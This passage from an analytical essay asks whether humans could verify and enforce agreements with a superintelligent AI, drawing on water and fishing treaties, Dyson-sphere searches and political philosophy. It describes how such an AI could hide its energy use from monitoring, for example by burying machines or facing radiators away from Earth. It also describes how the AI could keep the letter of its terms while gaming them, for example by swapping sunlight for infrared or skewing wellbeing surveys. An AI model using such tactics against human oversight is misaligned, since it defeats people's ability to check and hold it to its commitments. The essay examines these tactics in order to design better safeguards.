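| 88 | $3.5\times10^{26}$ | 0.00000005% | $3.5\times10^{24}$ |

By year 88 the AI is using nearly all of the Sun's output, and the fixed grant is negligible by comparison. But for almost 40 years the 1% grant gives humans less than the fixed one, and at the start it gives them very little.

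Negotiators could ask for a share or a fixed amount, whichever is larger. The *Treaty Relative To The Utilization Of Waters Of Colorado And Tijuana Rivers* (1944) has a similar clause. It gives the United States a third of the water that reaches the Rio Grande from six Mexican tributaries, and that third must average at least 350,000 acre-feet a year over each five-year cycle. If drought causes a shortfall, Mexico has to make it up in the next cycle.

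Under the same treaty, a fixed amount can become a fraction. In an extraordinary drought, Mexico's guaranteed 1.5 million acre-feet from the Colorado falls in proportion to the cut in American consumption. To check the reduction, Mexico would have to know how much water Americans were using. Mexico can also receive up to 200,000 acre-feet more in a year of surplus, but the American half of the joint commission decides whether there is one. An AI that reported its own total would have the same advantage, because humans would need that figure to check their share.

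### Could humans see the total?

Physics gives humans some help, because the AI's machines would give off heat, and in space the only way to shed heat for long is to radiate it. If the AI surrounded the Sun with a complete shell of collectors at the Earth's distance, the shell would warm up until its outer surface radiated as much as it absorbed. (The inner surface radiates too, but that heat only lands on other parts of the shell.) With $\sigma = 5.67\times10^{-8}$, the constant that relates a surface's temperature to its radiation,

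$$4\pi d^2\,\sigma T^4 = L \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\left(\frac{1361}{5.67\times10^{-8}}\right)^{1/4}\approx 394\ \text{K}$$

That is about 120°C. Such a shell would glow most brightly in the infrared, at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres.

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that advanced civilisations might build such collectors, now called Dyson spheres, and astronomers have since looked for this glow around other stars. The results of these searches are a fair guide to how well people can measure someone else's energy use from outside.

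Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, used the WISE infrared satellite to examine about 100,000 galaxies. They found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. In 50 galaxies, the infrared was consistent with more than 50%. Dust is the likely explanation, since it also absorbs starlight and radiates it as heat. In a galaxy with almost no dust, waste heat equal to a few percent of the starlight would stand out. The method detects heat between about 100 and 600 K, so it could miss much colder structures.

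Single stars have been harder to judge. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars and found a handful of small red ones with extra infrared amounting to 7 to 17% of their total light. The stars looked too old to have the dust that surrounds young ones. Other astronomers then detected radio waves near several of them. Small red stars rarely give off steady radio waves, which suggested that these came from something else in the same direction.

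Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe two of the candidates that had shown no radio waves. Each star had a distant galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) away from it in the sky. WISE blurs its longer-wavelength images over 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it had merged the star and the galaxy into one source. The apparent waste heat was light from the galaxies, emitted more than four billion years ago.

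Astronomers can rule out nearly complete shells around many stars, but an AI using 1% of a distant star's light would probably go unnoticed. Zackrisson and colleagues call earlier limits on partial shells relatively weak, because many natural sources give off extra infrared.

Humans would have a much better view of their own star, although dust between the planets could still hide some energy use. This dust absorbs and re-emits roughly a ten-millionth of the Sun's light. Astronomers have measured that glow and would notice if it doubled, but they might miss a thin swarm of small collectors that added only 1% to it. Such a swarm would use about $4\times10^{17}$ watts, twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A 1% share of that power would be nearly 200 times what people use today.

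### Where the heat might not show

An AI could bury its machines and let the surrounding rock absorb the heat. Warming a cubic kilometre of rock by 100 degrees takes about $2.4\times10^{17}$ joules. To hide 20 terawatts for a century, the AI would have to warm about 260,000 cubic kilometres by that much, which is a block 64 kilometres on each side. A large asteroid contains enough rock. To hide as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight for the same time, the AI would have to warm about a tenth of the Moon. Burial can therefore hide activity that is large by human standards but small for a superintelligence. The AI could also put its radiators on the side facing away from the Earth, and humans would then need telescopes elsewhere in the solar system to detect them.

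Stored energy gives off no heat at all until someone uses it. According to *Dyson Spheres* (2020), a very large, cold shell could in principle turn up to 99.9% of starlight into useful work. If the AI spent that work on computing, it would come back as heat. But the AI could put it into lifting material away from planets. Taking Jupiter apart would absorb the Sun's whole output for about 170 years, and a heat survey would show very little. (People would notice that Jupiter was going.)

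Matter is easier to measure than energy because nobody can hide its gravity. Astronomers can calculate the mass inside an orbit from the motion of other bodies, but this doesn't tell them who controls the mass or what it is made of. An AI that promised people "1% of the matter" could therefore give them hydrogen when they needed iron and phosphorus.

Light also takes time to arrive, about four hours from Neptune and more than four years from the nearest star beyond the Sun. If the AI spread to stars a thousand light-years away, humans who were owed a fraction of the energy and matter there would always have information a thousand years out of date, and could wait at least another thousand years for a response to any complaint.

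### The same watts without daylight

Humans could avoid all these difficulties by asking for a fixed amount of energy, but they would also have to specify what kind. Suppose the AI builds a complete shell around the Sun, halfway to the Earth, that absorbs all the sunlight, uses it and radiates it away as heat. People on Earth would see a dark disc 60 degrees wide in place of the Sun. But the power reaching each square metre is $L/4\pi d^2$, where $L$ is the Sun's total power output and $d$ is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The size of the shell doesn't affect this figure, so a meter that measured total power would still read 1,361 watts per square metre. An AI that had promised $1.74\times10^{17}$ watts would have kept its promise, even though the Earth received heat instead of sunlight.

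At half the Earth's distance the shell's temperature is $394\times\sqrt2$, or about 557 K. Plants need light with wavelengths between about 0.4 and 0.7 micrometres. A body at 557 K gives off less than a trillionth of its power at wavelengths that short, so all the plants on Earth would share about 135 kilowatts, roughly the output of one car engine, and photosynthesis would stop. The planet would probably stay warm at first, but its climate would be hard to predict, because clouds and ice reflect infrared poorly and the air would absorb much of it before it reached the ground.

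The infrared is also worth less to machines. Radiation from a body at temperature $T$ carries energy $E$ and entropy of $\tfrac43E/T$. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and no machine can destroy it, so even a perfect machine has to spend some of the incoming energy on passing the entropy to its surroundings, at temperature $T_0$. The fraction left over for useful work is at most

$$1-\frac43\,\frac{T_0}{T}+\frac13\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^4$$

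Physicists call this the Landsberg limit, and *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) applies it to shells around stars. With surroundings at 288 K, close to the Earth's average surface temperature, the limits are:

| Source of the radiation | Temperature | Brightest wavelength | Most work anyone could extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 5,772 K | 0.5 micrometres | 93% |
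| Shell at half the Earth's distance | 557 K | 5 micrometres | 33% |
| Shell just inside the Earth's orbit | 394 K | 7 micrometres | 12% |

A third of the Earth's share of sunlight is about 2,900 times the energy people use now. With enough warning and the right machines, humans might run lamps and greenhouses on a small part of it. But forests, grasslands and plankton would die, and most people would run out of food long before anyone could build the greenhouses.

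Negotiators might ask for a fixed amount of useful work, which physicists call exergy, instead of a fixed number of watts. But the AI could then keep its promise by sending infrared at nearly three times the wattage, which would heat the Earth by more than 70 degrees. A safer agreement would set a minimum and a maximum for each band of wavelengths, based on measurements taken before the signing.

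### Salt in the Colorado

Mexico had the same problem when its share of the Colorado River turned salty, because the 1944 treaty let the United States supply the promised volume of water "from any and all sources".

The negotiators knew the treaty lacked a quality standard, but each government told its own critics what they wanted to hear. *Mexican Water Treaty*, a critique of the treaty, reprints testimony from the U.S. Senate hearings, where Senator Downey asked Tipton, one of the American negotiators, whether the United States could meet its obligation with water that nobody could use. Tipton replied, "Yes, sir", and added that the two sides had argued the question strenuously in the negotiations. In Mexico, officials told worried engineers and lawyers that the same treaty contained enough safeguards.

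For years it made no difference, because the water averaged about 750 parts per million of salt and Mexico usually received more than its guaranteed volume. But in 1961, Arizona's Wellton-Mohawk district began draining its salty water into the river system just as dry years cut the surplus. Dregne (1975) reports in *Salinity Aspects of the Colorado River Agreement* that salinity at Morelos Dam, where Mexico diverts most of its water, rose from about 800 parts per million in 1960 to nearly 1,500 in 1962. Mexico sent a formal protest in November 1961.

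American officials disagreed about what they owed Mexico. In *Memorandum from McGhee to Woodward*, McGhee, at the State Department, accepted that the treaty did not guarantee water quality but thought that custom and good will "morally" required usable water. In August 1963 Thomas Mann, the American ambassador to Mexico, wrote in *Telegram 504 from Mexico City* that the problem "was deliberately created by us" on the theory that the United States was free to dump salt on its neighbour because the treaty did not mention water quality. The district was sending nearly four times as much salt downstream as normal irrigation required, and 300,000 people depended on the valley below.

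Mann also explained why the United States should give way. Mexico might go to the World Court and would probably win. It might also elect a president hostile to the United States. Although Mexico was much the weaker party, it was upstream of Texas on the Rio Grande, so even an American victory would hurt the United States by confirming Mexico's right to send salty water to Texas farmers.

It still took ten more years. Under a 1965 agreement, the United States diverted some of the drainage around the dam and replaced part of that water, which lowered the salinity to about 1,245 parts per million. Mexican officials thought their crops could tolerate 1,230 at most, so Mexico had to give up some of its volume to get better water, and let a further 40,000 to 75,000 acre-feet a year run to waste without replacement.

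The International Boundary and Water Commission's *Minute No. 242* (1973) finally set a standard. From mid-1974, most of the water delivered to Mexico could average no more than 115 parts per million, plus or minus 30, saltier than the water at Imperial Dam, the last big diversion on the American side. The United States would also pay for a drain to carry the salty water to a marsh near the Gulf of California.

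This relative standard also has a gap. Dregne cites a forecast that without new controls the water at Imperial Dam would reach 1,200 parts per million by 1980. Mexico would have received water at about 1,315, above the level it considered usable, even though the United States had fully complied. The river never became that salty. California's farmers also drew water from Imperial Dam, so the United States had its own reasons to control the salt. Tying your share to your neighbour's protects you if your neighbour needs the same thing. An AI doesn't need to grow crops, so it could keep a promise to give humans energy "of the same quality as the AI uses" and still leave the Earth without sunlight.

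### Half of the salmon

A party with a fixed share gets less if the total shrinks, even when the split stays fair. If a stock of ten million fish falls to one million, a half share falls from five million to 500,000.

In 1854 and 1855 the tribes of what is now western Washington State signed treaties with the United States. According to the court's opinion in *United States of America et al., Plaintiffs, v. State of Washington*, they gave up their land west of the Cascade Mountains and north of the Columbia River in return for small reservations, money and guarantees, above all the right to keep fishing. The treaties secured this right "in common with" other citizens but did not state the tribes' share as a number. Over the next century commercial boats took most of the salmon, and the state arrested tribal members for fishing.

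In 1974 a federal judge, George Boldt, ruled that the tribes could take up to half of the harvestable fish, meaning those that people can catch without endangering future runs. The state resisted, and its supreme court struck down the rules that state officials had written to carry out the split, so the federal court took over much of the management of the fishery, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Ass'n v. Tollefson* (1977). In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the principle. It ruled that the tribes' share could reach 50% but no more than they needed for "a moderate living", according to the Justice Department's *U.S. v. Washington*.

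The tribes then had half of a declining total. One cause of the decline was the state's culverts, the pipes that carry streams under roads. Many let water through but stopped salmon, which have to swim back up the streams to spawn. These culverts cut off about a thousand miles of streams. In 1980 a district court held that the treaties also protected the fish's habitat, but five years later an appeals court threw out that ruling because it was too general and not tied to a concrete dispute.

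In 2001, twenty-one tribes and the federal government went to court over Washington State's culverts, according to Justia's *United States v. Washington* (2017). The district court found in 2007 that the culverts had reduced the salmon runs. The Ninth Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court for the region, noted that Washington claimed it could block every salmon stream into Puget Sound without violating the treaties. On that reading, the tribes would have kept their right to half the fish even if no fish were left.

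The State of Washington (2018) made serious arguments in its petition to the U.S. Supreme Court. It said that the federal government had itself supplied the culvert design, that replacements would cost several billion dollars, and that many of them wouldn't help salmon. It also said the tribes had shown no clear connection between the culverts and their catch. Because many things can shrink the total being shared, a fractional share leads to this kind of dispute about causes, much like the one over dead trees at Trail.

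In June 2018, 44 years after the tribes won their half, the Supreme Court split four to four, with one justice recused because he had heard an earlier version of the case. The tie left the lower court's order in place. OPB reported that the state had to fix the worst culverts by 2030, but the justices hadn't settled whether the treaty right includes a right to habitat.

A superintelligence could shrink the total without destroying anything. If it owed humans 1% of the energy it used, and then found a way to do the same computing with a hundredth of the energy, the humans' grant would fall by 99% while the AI lost nothing. The tribes could at least count the fish and appeal to a court that could overrule the state.

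### How much is enough?

The Supreme Court's limit of "a moderate living" assumes that a good life takes a certain amount of resources and that anything beyond it adds little. This is true on some views of human good. On other views, every additional unit of resources makes the world better. The total view in population ethics, for example, implies this if more resources could support more happy people. Intermediate views hold that more always helps but each increase matters less. For example, every tenfold increase might add the same benefit.

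The table compares these views for ten billion people, using invented assumptions. On the first view, the good reaches its maximum at 10 kilowatts per person, roughly what an American uses. On the second, it starts at 100 watts per person, the power a human body runs on, and rises by the same amount each time that power grows tenfold. On the third, it is proportional to energy. Each figure is a percentage of the good that humans could get from the Sun's whole output.

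| What humans get | Soon satisfied | Same gain from each tenfold increase | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilowatts each ($10^{14}$ watts) | 100% | 14% | Almost nothing |
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 100% | 36% | 0.00000005% |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 100% | 86% | 1% |

If the first view is right, humans need only about 0.06% of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, provided it is real sunlight. Mohseni's share of $1/s$ fits this view, since welfare in his model levels off. People who hold this view can accept a fixed amount and avoid measuring the total. If the third view is right, a treaty that saved only the Earth's sunlight would give away practically everything of value. People who hold that view need a fraction of the total, which is the kind of share humans are worst at checking.

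The two groups can agree on a clause without agreeing on philosophy, because a guarantee of today's sunlight or 1% of the AI's energy, whichever is larger, gives each something. The first group might be tempted to trade away the 1%, since they have no use for it. But later generations may disagree, and by then the AI would have built on everything the first treaty gave up.

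## What could humans lose while every measured term was kept?

Suppose a superintelligence accepted that clause, along with good terms from the other three families, and kept all of them for a hundred years. Nine billion people are alive. Death rates are lower at every age than at the signing, and the average life lasts 90 years. The AI's machines have never entered the inhabited continents. Air, temperature and rivers have stayed within their old ranges, and full daylight still reaches the ground. Independent groups in every country have confirmed all this.

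The AI now runs the oceans, the Moon and the planets, and it turns back every rocket people launch. Parliaments still meet, but they mostly pass laws the AI has drafted, because countries that wrote their own fell behind. For sixty years scientists have discovered nothing that the AI didn't already know. The AI also makes most of the world's medicines, though the agreement doesn't mention them. It has never withheld any, but presidents are careful not to offend it.

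In this invented world, the AI has complied generously and does not, for example, keep people sedated in dormitories. Any losses therefore come from what the terms left out. People will disagree about how large those losses are because they disagree about what makes a human life go well.

### Options nobody took

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge a life by a person's capabilities, meaning what that person is really able to do and be. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen compares a rich person who fasts with a poor person who starves. Both eat too little, but only the rich person could choose to eat more, and a record of their calories wouldn't show that difference.

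Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, planning one's own life, living with others, relating to other species, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. Population and health terms cover the first two. Non-interference terms protect bodily integrity from the AI but not from a violent husband or policeman, and land and energy terms give people some control over their material surroundings. None of the four families of terms covers the rest.

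People could secure many of these capabilities for themselves on their own land. But a term that keeps the AI out of human territory also keeps it out of a country that bars girls from school. Nussbaum wants every person to reach a minimum, so a good average wouldn't satisfy her. Sen adds that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Someone who can't walk needs more equipment and energy than others to get across a town, so equal shares of energy don't give people equal capabilities.

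### A kind master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* describes a group of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves are fairly free, and a slave who learns to stay on the master's good side becomes freer still. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which looks back to the Roman republic, find this absurd. They think of freedom as non-domination, or not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power.

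In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit says that one agent dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or threatening to do any of these. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but doesn't. The worker can speak out only because the employer allows it. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow argues that even a kind superintelligence would dominate humans in this way, because it could overrule their choices, and that humans would be like the pets of a good owner.

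An AI could meet every outcome term and still dominate everyone, because the terms measure what it has done and domination depends on what it could do.

Whether the agreement would reduce the domination depends on what it takes to control power. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, effective rules that everyone knows must reliably constrain the power, even if circumstances change. An AI that couldn't break its word would meet this standard for everything the agreement lists, and humans would remain dominated only in matters it leaves out, such as medicines. On the other account, the people affected must control the power themselves. For example, if Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on a day's notice, Bob has power over her but holds it on her instructions. A superintelligence wouldn't hold its power on anyone's instructions.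 Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from the gap in ability.

Some philosophers reply that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. If they are right, people would be nearly as free as anyone can be under a very steady AI that kept its terms for a century. Pettit answers that a master with a reliably good character is still a master. Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects instead that even if people are right not to want to be dominated, it might not follow that they should want no friendly superintelligence to exist. Many believers think that God could overrule any choice they make, yet few of them wish that God did not exist.

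The philosopher Niko Kolodny gives a rival account of what is wrong with having a master. As Pettit reports it, Kolodny objects mainly to subordination, which means ranking beneath another person. He limits this to natural persons who deal with each other and register the difference in power. An AI isn't a natural person, so on his account humans living under one might not be subordinated, although he accepts that being subject to an alien power can be objectionable.

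### Losing influence peacefully

Humans could also lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Today's governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AIs did the work, nearly every state would be in that position. Each loss would make the next more likely, since companies that had replaced their workers could spend the profits on lobbying.

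Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer but have less and less influence over what happens. The four families of terms would prevent most of the absolute kind but do very little about the relative kind, which good figures for health and energy could hide. The paper compares relative disempowerment to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and have stronger ties with each other than ever, but are marginal in the countries around them.

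Some doubt that the process is likely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. In the invented world the process has already happened, so the remaining question is whether it is bad.

Matthew Barnett argued that a loss of human influence need not be bad, in a comment on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. Humans could likewise live on what they own, as retirees do, under laws that protect them. Barnett added that AIs' interests may count too, so a flourishing AI civilisation could be worth having even if humans played a small part.

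In an invented example, humans own 90% of all capital at the signing and AIs own the rest. Human capital grows by 5% a year and AI capital by 10%. After a century, humans are about 130 times richer but own only 8% of all capital. Barnett would care mostly about the increase in wealth, and Kulveit and colleagues about the reduced share. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge, who draws the opposite lesson from the same aristocrats, because they owned a great deal when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost their power.

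When a commenter asked what "lawfully" could mean once AIs held the power, Barnett replied that each of us is already helpless against everyone else combined, yet the law still protects us. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because "everyone else" consists of people who are just as helpless alone and want the same protection. Another comment asked how such laws would bind a superintelligence, and whether dolphins could ever have made a law that kept humans out of their waters. That objection doesn't apply if the AI keeps its word, and the remaining disagreement is then about whether influence matters for its own sake.

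### The rest of the future

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts as an existential catastrophe anything that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential for desirable development, even if nobody dies. Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020). His examples include a "desired dystopia", a bad future that the people in it want. Both might consider the invented world an existential catastrophe.

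By Bostrom's figures, if a billion people could live on the Earth for another billion years, that would allow about $10^{16}$ lives of a century each, or $10^{18}$ years of life. If people could settle the galaxies within reach, he estimates at least $10^{34}$ years. On this view, an agreement that kept people on the Earth would preserve about one part in $10^{16}$ of the potential.

The resource share doesn't fix this. After a century the AI may be using the Sun's whole output, and the humans' 1% would be about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They could use hardly any of it on the Earth without overheating the planet, and the AI turns back the rockets that could take people elsewhere to use the rest. Negotiators who care about the long run would need to ask for places beyond the Earth as well as energy.

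Someone who thinks only people who will actually exist can lose anything may not count this as a loss. Another reply is that AIs would fill the galaxies instead, which is some consolation if the AIs have experiences worth having. If they don't, the result might be what Bostrom, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, calls a "Disneyland with no children".

### How fragile is value?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future shaped by almost all human values could still be nearly worthless if one were missing. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the wish for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. On this view, four families of terms capture so little of what people value that they would secure almost nothing.

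The argument is strongest against an AI that arranges people's lives according to its own idea of what is good for them. If the AI doesn't interfere, people arrange their own lives, and negotiators don't have to list jokes, weddings or football, because living, healthy people with some space will produce them. Most people today have almost no influence on their own governments, let alone on the next billion years, and many say their lives go well. So survival, health and space may secure most of what most people want.

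This reply seems right about daily life, provided all four families of terms are kept. A headcount alone would let the AI decide how people live. But people who are content with little influence today live in a world where humans collectively decide what happens next, and they may care about that more than they have had reason to say.

### Could humans add the missing goods?

Negotiators could add terms that cover some of these losses. To test what people are able to do, inspectors could ask a random sample of them to try, for example, moving to another town or criticising the government in print. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of popular content that humans made, and how complicated laws have become. They admit that for many of these systems nobody has an external reference point to measure against. An AI could also meet a quota of human-made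 songs with songs that nobody hears.

Other goods change when someone supplies them to meet a target. If the AI promised that 80% of people would have a close friend, it might arrange the friendships, and people who found out would feel cheated. If it promised 90% turnout at elections, it could keep the promise by getting people to the polls, even if their votes had no effect.

Domination can't be measured, and a loss of long-run potential might become clear only once it was irreversible. The parties would also have to agree on a list of outcomes to measure. Sen refused to endorse a fixed list of capabilities because he thought people should keep deciding through public discussion which ones matter, and a permanent agreement would end that discussion once signed.

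### Asking people how their lives are going

A simpler idea is to survey people and promise a minimum average score. The best current model is *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), for which the polling company Gallup surveyed 202,898 adults in 21 countries and Hong Kong, mostly in 2023. Its main index averages twelve answers on a scale from 0 to 10, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

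Indonesia had the highest average, 8.10, and Japan the lowest, 5.89. The United States scored 7.11. The average was about 7.0 for adults under 50 and rose to 7.36 for those over 80, whereas earlier research on life satisfaction had mostly found a dip in middle age. People with jobs averaged 7.20 and unemployed people 6.51. People in richer countries tended to report less meaning in their lives.

These answers capture things that the four families miss. Japan has one of the longest life expectancies in the world, so a health term would rate it near the top, but it scores low on the index. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating the averages as a ranking, since people in different countries may understand the questions and the scale differently. They don't think this fully explains Japan's low score, because Japan also scores low on yes-or-no questions. The index covers only individual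 well-being and leaves out politics, partly because cultures agree less about what makes a good government. The wider survey does ask whether people feel they have a political voice.

Such a survey loses respondents even when nobody is trying to distort it. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% of people answered again in the second round. If a population's true average is 7.0 and the 38% who drop out average 6.4, those who remain average about 7.4. Statisticians can adjust for this only as far as they know what makes people drop out, so an AI could raise the score by giving unhappy people a reason not to answer.

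The AI could also change how people rate the same lives. If the agreement promised an average rating of 7, the AI could improve people's circumstances or persuade them to expect less, and persuasion might take far fewer resources. A survey also wouldn't reliably detect domination, even if every answer was sincere, because people can be dominated without knowing it, as Pettit notes.

### Sour grapes

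People also learn to want less without anyone persuading them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster analyses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox believes what he says, and without noticing, he has stopped wanting what he can't have. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Of the widowers, 48.5% said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Widows generally had less food and care than widowers, so their better answers probably didn't reflect better health. Sen thought they had learned to accept their condition. If an agreement had required an AI only to ensure that those widows reported good health, the AI could have met it without improving their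 food or care.

In the invented world, people born eighty years after the signing have never seen a parliament write its own laws. They might sincerely say they don't miss it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what everyone wants, including the modern Western taste for individual freedom. That makes it risky to dismiss these people's answer on the grounds that they have adapted to their circumstances. Someone would then have to decide what people really want, and the AI might offer to do it.

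Elster offers a partial test, since an adapted preference tends to reverse when the options change. The fox may want the grapes once they are within reach. Humans could keep a few regions that write their own laws without the AI's drafts, let people move in and out, and see who stays. They would learn something about self-government, but they couldn't run a similar test on the settlement of other galaxies.

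### How much each view would get

Each rating in the table is a judgement of how much a family of terms would secure of what a view values, assuming the AI keeps the terms.

| What the view values | Population and health | Territory | Physical non-interference | Resource shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, health and space | Most: the terms promise life and health directly | Most: people get the space | Much: air, water and bodies stay safe | Much: daylight grows food |
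| Happiness | Some: less illness and grief, but healthy people can be miserable | Some: room for family and friends | Some: less pain from injury and poison | Some: less poverty, but little gain beyond comfort |
| Capabilities | Some: two of Nussbaum's ten | Some: room for the others, which local rulers may deny | Some: bodily integrity, against the AI only | Some: people differ in what they can do with a share |
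| Non-domination | None: masters can keep people healthy | Little: the AI could still enter at will | Little: the AI's acts change but its power doesn't | Little: a share helps only if it lets people resist or do without the AI |
| Influence over the future | Little: people must exist to have any | Some: self-rule inside the border, none outside | Little: persuasion and trade remain | Some: people depend less on the AI's supplies |
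| Long-run potential | Little: no extinction, but perhaps no growth | Little: the Earth is a tiny part of what people could settle | Little: it may protect only the Earth | Little: 1% at most, if people have somewhere to use it |

Several of these ratings depend on factual questions. If people left alone on their land reliably rebuilt schools, courts and friendships, the capabilities rating would improve a lot. If settling other stars proved impossible, the terms would cover much more of the remaining potential. The ratings also depend on whether happiness reports track happiness, and whether an AI could be so firmly bound by its word that it could no longer interfere at will.

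Evidence of this kind would not settle whether a power that is never used does harm, or whether people who never come to exist lose anything. Barnett's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues involves both a question of fact and a question of value. The question of fact is whether AIs will have experiences, which nobody knows. Even if they did, people could still disagree about whether the AIs' happiness would make up for humans no longer deciding what happens to the world.

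## Would rights to decide protect humans better than guaranteed results?

Most of the losses in the invented world came from decisions in which people had no real say. The AI drafted the laws, turned back the rockets and controlled the medicines, and no term in the agreement covered any of this. Negotiators could try to close the gap with procedural rights, which let people take part in a decision or block it. For example:

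- A veto: the AI may not build anything within 100 kilometres of a town unless the town's council agrees.
- A vote on amendments: nobody may change the agreement unless two-thirds of voters approve.
- An appeal: people whose wells run dry can complain to a panel of human judges, and the AI must do what the panel orders.
- A right to leave: a region that relies on the AI's hospitals may switch to its own, and the AI must help it do so.

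Rights to decide address domination more directly than a guaranteed population size does, because they give people some control over the AI's power. But a stronger party can override them. The Fort Laramie treaty gave the Sioux a veto over the loss of more land, and the United States overrode it.

### Who decides what the agreement leaves out?

The best argument for rights to decide is that no list of guaranteed results can cover everything. Grossman and Hart use the term "residual right of control" for the right to decide whatever a contract doesn't mention, and they define ownership as having that right. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates the idea with a two-period example of a power plant and the coal mine next door.

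In the first period, the power company can spend 20 on a boiler that suits this mine's coal. The two firms sign a supply contract, but they can't list every impurity that might matter. In the second period, the troublesome impurity turns out to be ash. Low-ash coal would make the boiler worth 50 to the power company and would cost the mine an extra 20 to dig, so switching to it creates a gain of 30.

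If the mine's owner decides which coal to dig, the power company has to pay the owner to switch to low-ash coal. Suppose they split the gain equally. The company would get 15, which is less than the boiler costs. It can foresee this, so it doesn't buy the boiler, and both firms miss out. If the company owns the mine, it can order the low-ash coal and keep the whole 30, so it buys the boiler.

Thirty years after signing an agreement that doesn't mention bacteria, a superintelligence might invent soil bacteria that double crop yields. If the agreement requires human consent for everything it doesn't expressly permit, people can refuse or bargain, even though nobody foresaw the invention.

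This protection has drawbacks. Hart points out that when the power company buys the mine, the mine's manager has less reason to think of improvements, because she now needs permission to use them. A general human veto could also delay things people badly want. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so a council that spent a year debating whether to allow a perfect vaccine could be responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths.

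Control also does little good if the other side is indispensable. In Hart's example, if nobody else could run the mine, its manager could demand a huge raise before obeying the new owner. The townspeople below the AI's dam would be in the same position if they owned the dam and only the AI could work the gates. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership also leaves out any rights that someone has taken by force. They could mostly ignore that problem because firms can turn to the courts.

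An agreement can also make rights depend on results. Hart describes a study of start-up companies by Kaplan and Strömberg, who found that investors often gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. An agreement with an AI could likewise give humans a wider veto whenever infant mortality rose above a threshold. However, the AI would have to give up control just when something had gone wrong, and no court could force it to.

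### Do elections prevent famines?

Amartya Sen made the best-known claim that procedures protect lives. In *Development as Freedom* and earlier work, he argues that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Famines usually kill a small part of the population, and a government can prevent them fairly easily by giving the poorest people work or money to buy food. Rulers who face elections and a free press have a strong reason to prevent them.

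India is his main example. In 1943, under British rule, two to three million people died in the Bengal famine. Officials played it down until a Calcutta newspaper, *The Statesman*, published photographs and then angry editorials, and large-scale relief followed. India became independent in 1947 and has had no famine on that scale since. When drought ruined harvests in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the state government employed almost five million people at the peak of its relief effort.

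Some cases don't fit the claim neatly. By one estimate, about 130,000 more people than usual died in the Maharashtra drought. In 2002 people starved in Malawi, which had held competitive elections since 1994. Estimates of the deaths range from several hundred to several thousand. Defenders can reply that these famines were small or that Malawi's democracy wasn't functioning well, but if every famine is taken to show that a democracy wasn't functioning, no famine could count as evidence against the claim.

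Sen also accepts that voting rights have a deeper limit. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was enough above China's to cause as many extra deaths about every eight years as China's great famine. Voters punished a visible disaster but tolerated slow malnutrition. A guaranteed limit on death rates would have counted deaths from both.

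Elections protected Indians from famine because a minister who let people starve could lose office. A superintelligence wouldn't hold elected office, so Sen's evidence supports giving people a vote only if the AI would lose something when they voted against it.

### Hong Kong after 1997

A powerful party can also keep a procedure in form and empty it. Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong in 1984, and Britain handed over the territory in 1997. China promised that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy and that its way of life would stay the same for 50 years. In 1990 China wrote these promises into the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution. Some of them were results and others were procedures:

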